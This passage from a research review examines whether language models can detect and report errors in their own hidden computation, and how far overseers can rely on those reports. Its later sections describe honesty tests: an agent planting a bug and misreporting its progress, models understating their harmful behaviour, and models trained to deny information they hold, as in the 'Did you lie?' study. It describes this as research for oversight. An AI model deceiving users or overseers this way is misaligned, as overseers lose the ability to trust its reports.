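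The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that detected whether Llama would succeed could also do well at predicting whether Qwen would. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations had a modest advantage of about 5% in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but no advantage on mathematical ones.

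The test on disagreements puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any sign that it got the answer right is now a sign that the target model got it wrong. This probably exaggerates the advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions, although there would be no advantage at all without some information specific to each model. It also makes the mathematics result more striking, since a model's own activations gave no advantage there even though the test favoured them.

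The difference between subjects makes sense if the private information concerns what a model has memorised. One model may have stored an obscure fact that another has not, while a calculation is more likely to be equally difficult for both. But the probes read the activations before the model answered, so they could have missed an error made while answering, such as computing 4 + 17 as 22.

When a model predicts whether an answer is correct, its ability can matter more than whether the answer is its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen could have done this by knowing more of the answers, so Llama may still have had some private information about its own correctness.

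Studies of other kinds of behaviour have had conflicting results on whether a model is a better guide to its own behaviour than other models are. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average of other models' predictions was a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own predictions, scoring +0.35 against +0.24. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its behaviour were more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations from models in other families. The Gemma 3 models had this advantage even though they don't write chains of thought, so reading its own chain of thought can't be the only way a model gains it. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because an average of several predictions is less noisy than a single one.

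Even a clear advantage in self-prediction may not help a model find its errors. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. The models might have done this by *self-simulation*, working out internally what they would answer and reporting a property of it. This works well for predicting an answer but poorly for checking one, because the simulation repeats the model's errors. If a model always computes 4 + 17 as 22, its simulation will make the same mistake, and the model will approve the wrong answer.

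### Describing a computation and sensing its failure

A model's account of its method can be wrong even when its computation worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, but wrongly described its method as carrying digits. That mistaken description doesn't show whether the model would have noticed a wrong sum.

A model may be able to sense an error without knowing how it computed the answer. Suppose a network estimates the size of a sum by one route and works out its last digit by another. If the estimate is about 95 but the network writes 65, the mismatch could lower its confidence. This could happen without the network being able to describe either route, and any claim that it carried digits would still be wrong.

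A model can also describe a process accurately without monitoring it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using hidden weights, such as how much each feature of a flat should count. The models were never shown the weights, but their reports of them correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. They may have been recalling stored facts about their preferences. Reporting a preference that is stable across many decisions also differs from noticing a slip that may happen only once.

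A model can write out every step of a mathematical solution and still not register a bad one. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four small open models rate their confidence as they worked through problems, and isolated 2,017 reasoning errors. At the first error in a solution, average ratings were still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least ten points on fewer than 9% of errors for Llama 3.1 8B, and on fewer than 1.6% for the other three models.

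The models could often act on doubt when someone else supplied it. When Theron inserted a confidence rating of 10% at the faulty step, they corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when he inserted 95%. Their main weakness was therefore detecting errors. They could reread every line, so the result doesn't suggest that they would be better at detecting errors in steps they hadn't written down.

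### A test that could separate four explanations

The most direct test is to alter a silent step and ask the model for a confidence rating. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, researchers could replace the internal 21 with 24. The model should then answer 55, since the remaining steps would compute 24 × 2 + 7.

No published study appears to have run this test. The closest experiments, on the post-answer signal, disrupted the tokens of the answer but not the steps that led to it.

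The prediction depends on where confidence comes from:

- If the model judges difficulty, its rating depends only on the question. The question hasn't changed, so it should be as confident in 55 as it normally is in 49.
- If confidence follows output consistency, it depends on how often repeated runs in the same internal condition would give the written answer. If the replacement produces 55 as reliably as the model normally produces 49, confidence should stay the same. If it works only half the time, confidence should fall.
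- If the model solves the problem again after answering, it should get 49, notice that this differs from 55, and lower its rating.
- If the model senses the faulty step, something in the network should register that 24 doesn't follow from 4 + 17, and its rating should fall.

A drop in confidence would therefore be ambiguous, since the model could have sensed the fault or just solved the problem again. To separate these, the researchers can also control what the model appears to have written. They can put 55 into a run with the normal 21, or put 49 into a run with the altered 24. With a replacement that works reliably, each explanation predicts a different pattern:

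| Silent step | Written answer | Judging difficulty | Output consistency | Solving again | Sensing the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 49 | High | High | High | High |
| 24 | 55 | High | High | Low | Low |
| 21 | 55 | High | Low | Low | High |
| 24 | 49 | High | Low | High | Low |

Output consistency predicts low confidence in the last two rows because the written answer isn't the one the model was about to give. Lindsey's experiment with the unintended word suggests that some models can directly compare what they wrote with what they were about to write, which would produce the same pattern.

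A real model might combine several of these processes. If A, B, C and D are the average ratings in the four rows, from top to bottom, the researchers can measure three effects:

answer effect = ½[(A + D) − (B + C)]

step effect = ½[(A + C) − (B + D)]

match effect = ½[(A + B) − (C + D)]

The answer effect measures how much the model's confidence depends on whether its written answer is right. Confidence would depend on this if the model solved the problem again. The step effect measures how much confidence depends on the faulty step, and the match effect measures how much it depends on whether the answer agrees with that step.

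Suppose the ratings are 90, 60, 40 and 70. In the simple version of the test, which compares only the first two rows, the rating drops by 30 points. That drop is always the sum of the answer effect and the step effect. Here the answer effect is 30 and the step effect is 0, so solving the problem again explains the whole drop, even though it looks like error sensing. The match effect is 20.

A step effect above zero would be evidence of privileged access. The first and last rows have identical text, and so do the middle two. An outside judge who saw only the text would give the same rating within each pair, so the step effect would be zero.

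A drop in confidence wouldn't by itself show that the model had sensed a reasoning error, because any change to the activations might make the model less confident. As a control, the researchers could replace the 21 with a 21 taken from another sum, such as 9 + 12, which disturbs the activations in a similar way but leaves the step correct. They could also reverse the test with (7 + 17) × 2 + 7, replacing the correct 24 with 21, to check that the model isn't just responding to the number 24.

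The alteration has to stop before the model rates its answer. Otherwise, if the model solves the problem again to check it, the same fault might produce 55 a second time. But the activations already altered at earlier tokens have to stay in place, or the model would have no trace of the fault to detect. The researchers should also avoid a simple rating out of 100, because models like Theron's give ratings so close to the maximum that a small effect could disappear. The probability that a model assigns to its answer being true would leave more room to see a difference.

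Changing the number may be the hardest part. Anthropic's swaps worked poorly for number words, whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present. Merin tried to replace an unwritten sum in Ouro-1.4B, a small model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. This changed the answer in only 4% of pairs of problems, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement.

An edit can also appear to work for the wrong reason. On another set of two-step sums, Merin found that a replacement changed the answer in 28% to 35% of pairs when it also altered traces of the digits in the question, but in only 1% to 3% when he excluded those traces. If an edit changes the model's representation of the 4 to a 7, 24 is the correct result of the altered sum, and the model would have made no faulty step to sense.

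Questions that combine two facts would be an easier place to start. When Merin replaced the unnamed country in such questions inside Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed to match 79 percentage points more often than with a random replacement. The spider question would fit the same design, with "spider" or "ant" as the silent step and 8 or 6 as the written answer. But a positive result there might not extend to arithmetic, since Ashuach and colleagues found private information about success on factual questions but none in mathematics.

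## Can training teach a model to flag unreliable hidden reasoning?

Training can make a model's confidence much more accurate, but the studies so far don't show that it makes the model better at sensing faults in its own silent computation. After training, a model's confidence ratings mostly reflect how strongly it favours its answer, or how well it does on familiar questions, and neither reveals a hidden mistake that the model makes every time.

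Researchers usually have a model answer many questions, mark the answers against known solutions, and reward the model when its confidence fits the marks. To train confidence in silent computation, they would make the model answer immediately. The marks have to come from outside the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats confidence as an exception among its examples because a model can't work out the target confidence on its own.

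### Why a squared error rewards honesty

Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no reward for admitting doubt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained this way gets the most reward by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

Suppose a model states a confidence c, and let z be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is (c − z)². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average error is

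p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's rating doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest average error by reporting the true probability. If p is 0.6, a rating of 0.6 has an average error of 0.24, and a rating of 0.9 has an average error of 0.33. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*, and they call the average squared error the *Brier score*.

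Other scores that look reasonable can encourage exaggeration. If researchers used the plain gap between c and z, the average error for p = 0.6 would be 0.48 at a rating of 0.6 but only 0.40 at a rating of 1, so the model would learn to claim certainty.

The squared error also leaves a loophole if researchers use it alone, because a model can give an absurd answer, rate it at zero and get a perfect score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method called RLCR that adds a point for a right answer:

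reward = z − (c − z)²

With an honest rating, this averages p − p(1 − p), which is p². The model therefore earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and rating it honestly. This result depends on how heavily the confidence penalty is weighted. If the penalty counted three times as much, an honestly rated answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a rating of zero would earn 0, so the model would gain by replacing its best answer with one it knew was wrong.

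### Calibrated but useless

The earlier model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity. Its average squared error is 0.24. If it could sort its answers into two equal groups, one 90% correct and the other 30% correct, and rated them 0.9 and 0.3, its accuracy would still be 60% and it would still be perfectly calibrated. But its average squared error would fall to 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21, and its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.81.

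The squared error favours a model that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but training may never produce such a model. Wang and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it solved in writing. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a set of harder problems than on an easier set, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

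They trace the problem to the ratings that models give before training. In three models, fewer than 5% of ratings were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding what it happens to try, so a rating that it hardly ever tries hardly ever gets reinforced. In their simplified model, the push towards a rating is

push = (chance of giving that rating) × (its average reward − the current average reward)

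Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between ratings of 0.9 and 0.3. The correct rating is 0.3, but how strongly training pushes the model towards it depends on how often the model already picks it. The push is 0.09 if the model picks 0.3 half the time, but only about 0.0036, roughly 25 times weaker, if it does so 1% of the time.

To fix this, they teach the model to use a wider range of ratings before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's mark, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. They then pick training examples so that every target appears equally often, and they train the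 model to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right. Across 16 sets of questions, this preparation improved calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

The targets suit the problem of hidden errors better than a success rate alone, because to match them the model must distinguish a failed attempt from a successful attempt at the same question, which it can't do by judging the question's difficulty.

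The squared error can also work without this preparation. Wu and colleagues used the same reward to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Its AUROC on very hard mathematics problems reached 0.902, compared with 0.786 after training only for right answers. The two studies used different models and training algorithms, and either might explain why their results differ. In both studies, the models reasoned in writing before they rated their answers.

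### What ten models learned about their immediate answers

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, studied something much closer to silent computation. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions that they had to answer without a chain of thought. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, such as 48213 × 87 with four possible products. The options for each multiplication had the same first and last digits, so a rough estimate wasn't enough.

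Each model's answer came from a single forward pass. The researchers took the probability it gave to the right option as its accuracy on that question. They also measured *output consistency*, which is how concentrated its probability was on a few options:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. The result is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. These invented cases show how consistency can differ from accuracy:

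| Probabilities of the four options | Right option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | First | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | Second | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% each | Any | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights and a linear probe to each model, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy using a squared-error loss. On topics left out of training, the new predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from ratings in words and the second from a probe.

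On science and medicine questions, the trained confidence mostly tracked how consistent the model's answers were, although the researchers had trained it to track accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were badly wrong when the model consistently chose a wrong option. Its accuracy was near zero on many questions, but it never predicted less than the 25% expected from guessing.

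This is why such training misses consistent errors. If a model always computes 4 + 17 as 22, it will put nearly all its probability on the resulting wrong answer, 51, and a measure of how firmly it favours that answer will be high. Yax and colleagues suggest that a firmly held false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one, so the model may have no internal sign of the error. People's perceptual confidence has a similar weakness, since it follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

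On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine, their confidence tracked consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on others. The models learned to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they learned to track accuracy later, and only for the questions they had trained on.

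Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outsider who learns a person's strengths by watching them work. That may not fully explain the arithmetic result, because every arithmetic question was a multiplication by a single digit. A predictor using only that category's success rate would have rated them all the same, producing no correlation. The predictor might have used finer clues, such as how many digits the larger number had. Or the added weights might have learned to multiply better than the original model, letting the predictor solve each problem and identify the ones the original would get wrong. An outside predictor could do either. Without a comparison to one, the 0.99 is not evidence that a model can sense its own faulty steps.

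The researchers also repeated the training with a probe halfway up the network. The predictor still tracked consistency, so it can't just be copying that information from the final output scores. The advantage of accuracy tracking on arithmetic nearly disappeared, which suggests that accuracy tracking relies on later layers.

### Is training uncovering something already there?

A model might have information about its errors but not use it when stating its confidence. Training could then work quickly by connecting the two. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* supports this for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's stated confidence tracked its uncertainty over the answer options better than chance even before task-specific training, and further training strengthened the link. Training it only to choose between answering and delegating also improved its confidence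 ratings, though the training examples contained no ratings. This transfer would be unlikely if the model had only learned to produce numbers that look right.

However, the study compared confidence with the model's uncertainty over the options, not with whether its answer was right. This uncertainty is close to output consistency, so better access to it would help when the model's probability is spread across several options, but not when the model gives a wrong answer high probability.

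Two other studies attribute the weakness to how models turn the internal signal into a report. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe can read well-calibrated information about accuracy from a model's activations, but the direction that encodes it is nearly perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The researchers corrected the ratings without retraining by reading the accuracy direction and steering the output to match. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training mainly changed the late layers, where the network turns its internal state into a rating. After training, the model gave low confidence to most of its errors, and its accuracy did not fall.

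These results explain how training can improve a model's confidence reports so much without giving it new information. They also imply that if the network holds no sign that a step went wrong, training it to report its internal signals better won't help it flag the error.

### Teaching an early predictor what a later one knows

Models tend to be better at judging whether an answer is correct after they have produced it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chances of being correct on mathematics problems with an average AUROC of 0.61 before answering and 0.77 afterwards. The paper's main experiment tests whether a predictor applied earlier can learn some of the information that becomes available later.

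The author first fitted a "teacher" probe to activations from after the answer, using the marks as labels. The teacher gives each answer a probability t of being right. He then trained a "student" to predict t from the activations before the answer, minimising the squared error. A target of 0.7 may carry more information than a mark of 1, because it distinguishes a shaky success from an easy one. The table gives average AUROCs for five open models. The "before" column is for a probe trained directly on the marks.

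| Subject | Before the answer | Distilled student | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Judging by these averages, the student closed more than half the gap in each subject, though the gap in mathematics was small to begin with. With only 25 examples, it was better calibrated than a probe trained directly on 25 marks, and it improved little after 300 or 400. It also worked on new sets of questions in the same subject, but transferred poorly between subjects, for instance from factual recall to mathematics.

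*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* offers a way to decide which questions deserve more work, using little compute. It can't help a model notice an error as it happens, because the student, a separate program that reads the model's activations, has access only to the state before the answer. If a model usually computes 4 + 17 correctly but gets it wrong this time, the student can't detect the error. Because the student is separate from the model, it also leaves the model's own report unchanged.

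*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give both ratings itself, one before reasoning and one after, with a separate target for each. The training used mathematics, and the tests used science and factual questions. On those tests, a 7-billion-parameter version was generally better calibrated than models trained to give a single rating. At 30 billion parameters, a rival method had lower calibration error than CALIBER but a much lower AUROC.

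### Rewarding confidence at intermediate steps

A reward for the final rating gives little information about where the reasoning went wrong. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding confidence at several points in a chain of thought. At each point, they made the model stop and answer several times to estimate its chance of success from there. They also used a small probe to estimate that chance from the model's activation at the same point. The model received a bonus for the gap between the probe's average estimate at points where at least half the answers were right and its average at the other points.

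If the probe gives 0.7 and 0.8 at two promising points and 0.3 and 0.4 at two unpromising ones, the gap is 0.40. The bonus trains the language model, not the probe, so it encourages the model to reason in a way that makes its prospects easier to read. These are the results for several versions of the reward on a 2025 school mathematics competition:

| Reward for confidence | Points rewarded | Accuracy | Calibration error |
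|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Final only | 36.6% | 0.317 |
| Gap | Final only | 32.8% | 0.201 |
| Squared error | Intermediate | 35.0% | 0.171 |
| Gap | Intermediate | 36.0% | 0.123 |

Moving the reward to intermediate points helped with either formula. The paper reports calibration rather than AUROC, but some indirect evidence suggests that the confidence estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones. Weighting the votes of repeated attempts by confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%, compared with a rise from 71.9% to 72.3% for a model trained only to give right answers.

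This still doesn't teach a model to recognise a bad step, because the target at each point is the chance of eventual success, which can stay high after a mistake if the model usually recovers. Wu and colleagues observed this problem in a critic, a second network that learned during training to predict the final reward. The critic's estimate fell when the written reasoning reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it.

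Wu and colleagues had more success when they asked a model to rate each claim in its final solution. They had marks only for the final answers, so they had to combine the ratings into one number. Multiplying the ratings can give a low number even when every rating is too high, since ten claims at 80% give a product of 11%. Using the lowest rating instead pushes the model to find the weakest claim. Measured against GPT-5's marks for the individual claims, AUROC rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 after training with the product and 0.788 with the minimum. A model can evidently learn something about which claims are weak from marks on final answers alone.

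Neither method is easy to apply to silent computation, which has no written claims to rate and no sentence breaks to stop at. Researchers could treat layers or filler tokens as intermediate points, but they would need a way to get an answer from each one. They could also change activations to create known faulty steps for training.

### Training on altered activations

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, did train models on changes to their own activations, though not on reasoning errors. They used the localisation test described earlier, with a concept injected into one of ten sentences. They injected concepts at random layers and strengths and trained the model to give the right sentence number. The tests used concepts that had not appeared in training. These are averages over all the layers and strengths tested, where guessing gives 10%:

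| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

When the researchers always injected at the same layer during training, Llama 1B reached only 28.2%. When they trained it on random patterns instead of concepts, it reached 14.9%. Varying the layer therefore helped, but the model seems to have learned to detect concept patterns rather than disturbances of any kind.

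The evidence that the skill transfers is mixed. Hahami and colleagues also tested Llama 1B on a task it had not been trained on, identifying which of two sentences had the stronger injection. Its average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2% after training, which they describe as generalisation, but 52.2% is about what guessing would give. Under the best combination of layer and strength, its score rose from 49.9% to 100%. That change is too large to be luck, so the training must have transferred under some conditions.

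The most successful version did little harm to other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 1B fell from 49.1% to 46.7% and Llama 8B from 69.6% to 67.7%. Training at a fixed layer lowered Llama 8B's score by nearly eight points.

Every training prompt contained an injection, and the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected one, so the model only had to say where it was. A model that flags unreliable reasoning must also recognize when nothing is wrong, but this training gave the model no chance to learn that, and the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

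Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the skill would extend to anomalous reasoning, where a faulty result is much less conspicuous than an injected concept. A fairer training set would replace intermediate results with plausible wrong ones. It would also include unaltered runs, and control runs with a correct result copied from another problem, so that the model could not succeed just by noticing a disturbance.

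### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Anthropic's researchers have changed a model's silent processing indirectly. Their work with the J-lens suggests that a model reasons partly with concepts it is ready to put into words. If so, teaching it what to say about a situation might change how it thinks in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this method *counterfactual reflection training*.

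The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and interrupted each at a random turn to ask a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. To produce a good reply, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones. They then removed the principles and trained the model on the reply alone, never on how to continue the task.

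In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test put it in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and now had to report its progress. Another gave it a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive. Lower scores are more honest:

| Test | Before training | After training | Trained model with the concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
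| Role with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column shows the results of a test of the explanation. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space before the model wrote anything. When the researchers deleted the directions for these words from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared in the bug test and about half disappeared in the role test. Deleting them from the untrained model made no difference in the bug test, so general damage from the deletion can't explain the loss there. In the role test, the deletion raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so general damage may account for part of the loss.

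This is strong evidence that training a model's reports can change processing it doesn't report. The paper tests the method only on honesty, not on reasoning errors. Researchers could adapt it by stopping a model before it answers, asking whether any step looks unreliable, and training it on a truthful reply.

The difficult part would be obtaining the truthful reply. In the honesty examples, the model could write a suitable reflection by reading the relevant facts in the transcript, but a faulty silent step doesn't appear there. If the researchers trained the model on general expressions of doubt, words like "error" might appear in the J-space on every hard sum, whether or not a step had failed. They would have to match each reply to what had happened inside that run.

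### Over-flagging, lost accuracy and better-looking reports

A model can make fewer confident errors by becoming less confident in all its answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reports that its training also lowered the model's confidence in right answers. This may be an improvement if the model was overconfident, but a fall in confident errors doesn't by itself show that the model has learned which answers are wrong.

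Wu and colleagues ran into a more serious form of over-flagging when they trained a model to abstain. They told it a threshold t, gave it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and took away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. An answer with a chance p of being right is worth giving if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is the same as p > t. If the threshold is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The rule is sound, but the model learned it badly. It abstained about as often whatever the threshold was. Even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer costs nothing, it refused so many questions that its accuracy often fell below that of a model with ordinary training. The researchers got better results by training the model to state a probability and applying the threshold afterwards.

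Rewards for confidence can also reduce accuracy when the model does answer. When Wang and colleagues compared their margin reward with RLCR, a model trained with RLCR on mathematics got 17.3% on graduate-level science questions, down from 28.0% before training. Its accuracy on mathematics was only slightly lower than that of a model rewarded only for right answers, so researchers who test only on the subject they trained on would miss such a loss. A network with the weights added by Yax and colleagues can no longer answer questions at all, so they keep the original model for answering.

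A model can learn to judge its answers in new subjects without learning to monitor its hidden steps. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained Qwen3-4B on obscure factual questions, where it was right only 5.8% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 before training. They call this a transferable skill, and the model had clearly learned more than which mathematics problems were hard. But it could have made the same gain by getting better at reading how firmly it favoured each answer, and Yax and colleagues found that this is the ability that transfers. The model also remained far too confident, with a calibration error of 0.459.

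To check whether training has improved a model's access to its silent steps, researchers could run the four-way test with an internal 21 or 24 both before and after training. If the model had only become better at judging difficulty or solving the problem again, its ratings would improve but the step effect would stay the same.

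## How far can overseers rely on a model's report?

Suppose a company uses a model to answer questions. It asks the model to check each answer and sends any that the model doubts to a person. Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B give an idea of how well this would work for trivia. Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right, then confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, that comes to roughly:

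| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the answer | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Model accepts the answer | 740 | 167 | 907 |
| Total | 755 | 245 | 1,000 |

About 84% of flagged answers are wrong, so a flag is a good reason to check the answer. The absence of a flag is much less informative, since it only lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 24.5% to about 18%.

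Gemma misses so many errors partly because it leans strongly towards accepting answers. An overseer who can see the model's probabilities for "Y" and "N" could correct for this by accepting only answers with a high probability of "Y". If the bell-curve assumptions behind d′ hold, a neutral cut-off would flag about 80% of the errors and 20% of the right answers. Only about 7.5% of the accepted answers would then be wrong, but people would have to check 347 answers instead of 93.

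These figures will differ for other models and tasks. Qwen 2.5 7B was about as sensitive to its errors as Gemma, with a d′ of 1.63. But when Gemma judged whether one sentence followed from another, it confirmed only 55% of its right answers in the neutral category and 34% of its wrong ones. About half of its flags in that category would be false alarms, and the error rate among accepted answers would fall only from 41% to 30%. The model's accuracy matters too. If a model got 95% of the trivia questions right and flagged right and wrong answers at the same rates as Gemma, it would flag 19 right answers and 16 wrong ones in every 1,000.

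### Why a warning may be missing

A model may fail to flag an error because its activations contain no sign of it, because the sign doesn't reach its report, or because something gives it a reason not to report it. An overseer with access to the activations can try to tell these apart by fitting a probe and by changing what the model stands to gain or lose from an admission:

| Reason for the missing warning | Probe | Report when the incentive changes | Remedy |
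|---|---|---|---|
| No internal signal | Finds nothing | Still no warning | Check the answer by other means |
| Signal doesn't reach the report | Finds the error | Still no warning | Read the activations, or train the report |
| Incentives shape the report | Finds the error | Warning appears | Remove the incentive, or use a separate source |

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a kind of error that leaves little internal sign. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. Recalling a true fact relies on the same kind of association. To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention from the words naming the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for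 correct answers.

About 16% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were associated errors. Existing detectors separated these from right answers with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. After being trained to refuse questions it would get wrong, the model refused 82% of the questions that led to other errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. Associated errors were also more common for famous subjects, where an overseer might be least inclined to check. They made up 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% of answers about those with the most.

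*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why a model may lack an internal signal that its answer is wrong. The model's activations must encode whether it will refuse a question or make up an answer, because the model itself determines that. Whether the answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may have no representation of the relevant facts. In this study, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. A signal may be more likely in arithmetic, because a network can recompute a sum but can't work out someone's birthplace. Probes can also miss values that are present, so a failed probe doesn't prove that there is no signal.

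*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can contain a signal that doesn't reach its report. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5007. In the two models with the most carefully matched alterations, linear probes detected the change with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, although the alterations used directions it had not seen in training.

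A rating may also reveal a signal that a yes-or-no question misses. Qwen2.5 7B always gave Ferrara the same answer about whether something had changed, but it was less confident in that answer after an alteration. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Asking for a rating is therefore an easy first remedy. But the alterations were artificial, and a method that detects them may not detect a faulty step in a sum.

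Incentives are harder to recognise because a model that avoids admitting something can look like one that doesn't know it. Rewording the question can help. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models understated their rates of harmful behaviour by 0.19 on average and by 0.42 on one benchmark. Most of this understatement disappeared when they were asked about AI assistants in general. But the general answers still predicted a particular model's behaviour poorly, with an average correlation of 0.16.

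A trained habit of denial can also keep a model from reporting what it detects, as removing Gemma's refusal direction suggested. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that adding a single trained vector raised Gemma's detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, even though the vector wasn't trained on those concepts. Gemma could evidently detect far more than it reported, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was a weak connection between detection and report or a trained habit of denial.

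### When the same fault spoils the check

Asking a model to check its answer twice may add little, because whatever caused the error can also affect the check. A model that repeats a sum to check it may make the same mistake again. The same is probably true of errors caused by association, since the association that leads a model to wrongly write "Chicago" can also make "Chicago" look right.

If Gemma's two checks missed errors independently, each missing 68%, both would miss about 46%, or 113 of the 245 errors in the example. If they always missed the same errors, both would miss 167. An overseer can find out which case is closer to the truth by running both checks on a set of known errors and counting how many they both miss.

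A shared cause would also explain why Gemma endorsed its own wrong answers more often than plausible ones from GPT-4o. Overseers can instead use a check that fails for different reasons, such as a calculator or a reference book. Written working can also help by giving a person or a program intermediate values to check. A second language model is a less independent check, since the models that Ashuach and colleagues compared mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions.

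### Reporting an error and reporting a deception

A model that reliably reports its failed calculations might still not report that it is deceiving someone. A model usually has no reason to hide a wrong sum, so reporting one accurately mainly requires detecting the error. A model that is deceiving a user already has the information it would need to report, but whatever leads it to deceive the user may also lead it to deceive an overseer.

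Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built models that hold information and deny having it. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. When it translated a user's sentence into French, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, and it used feminine forms. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew but should deny it, then replied that it had no information.

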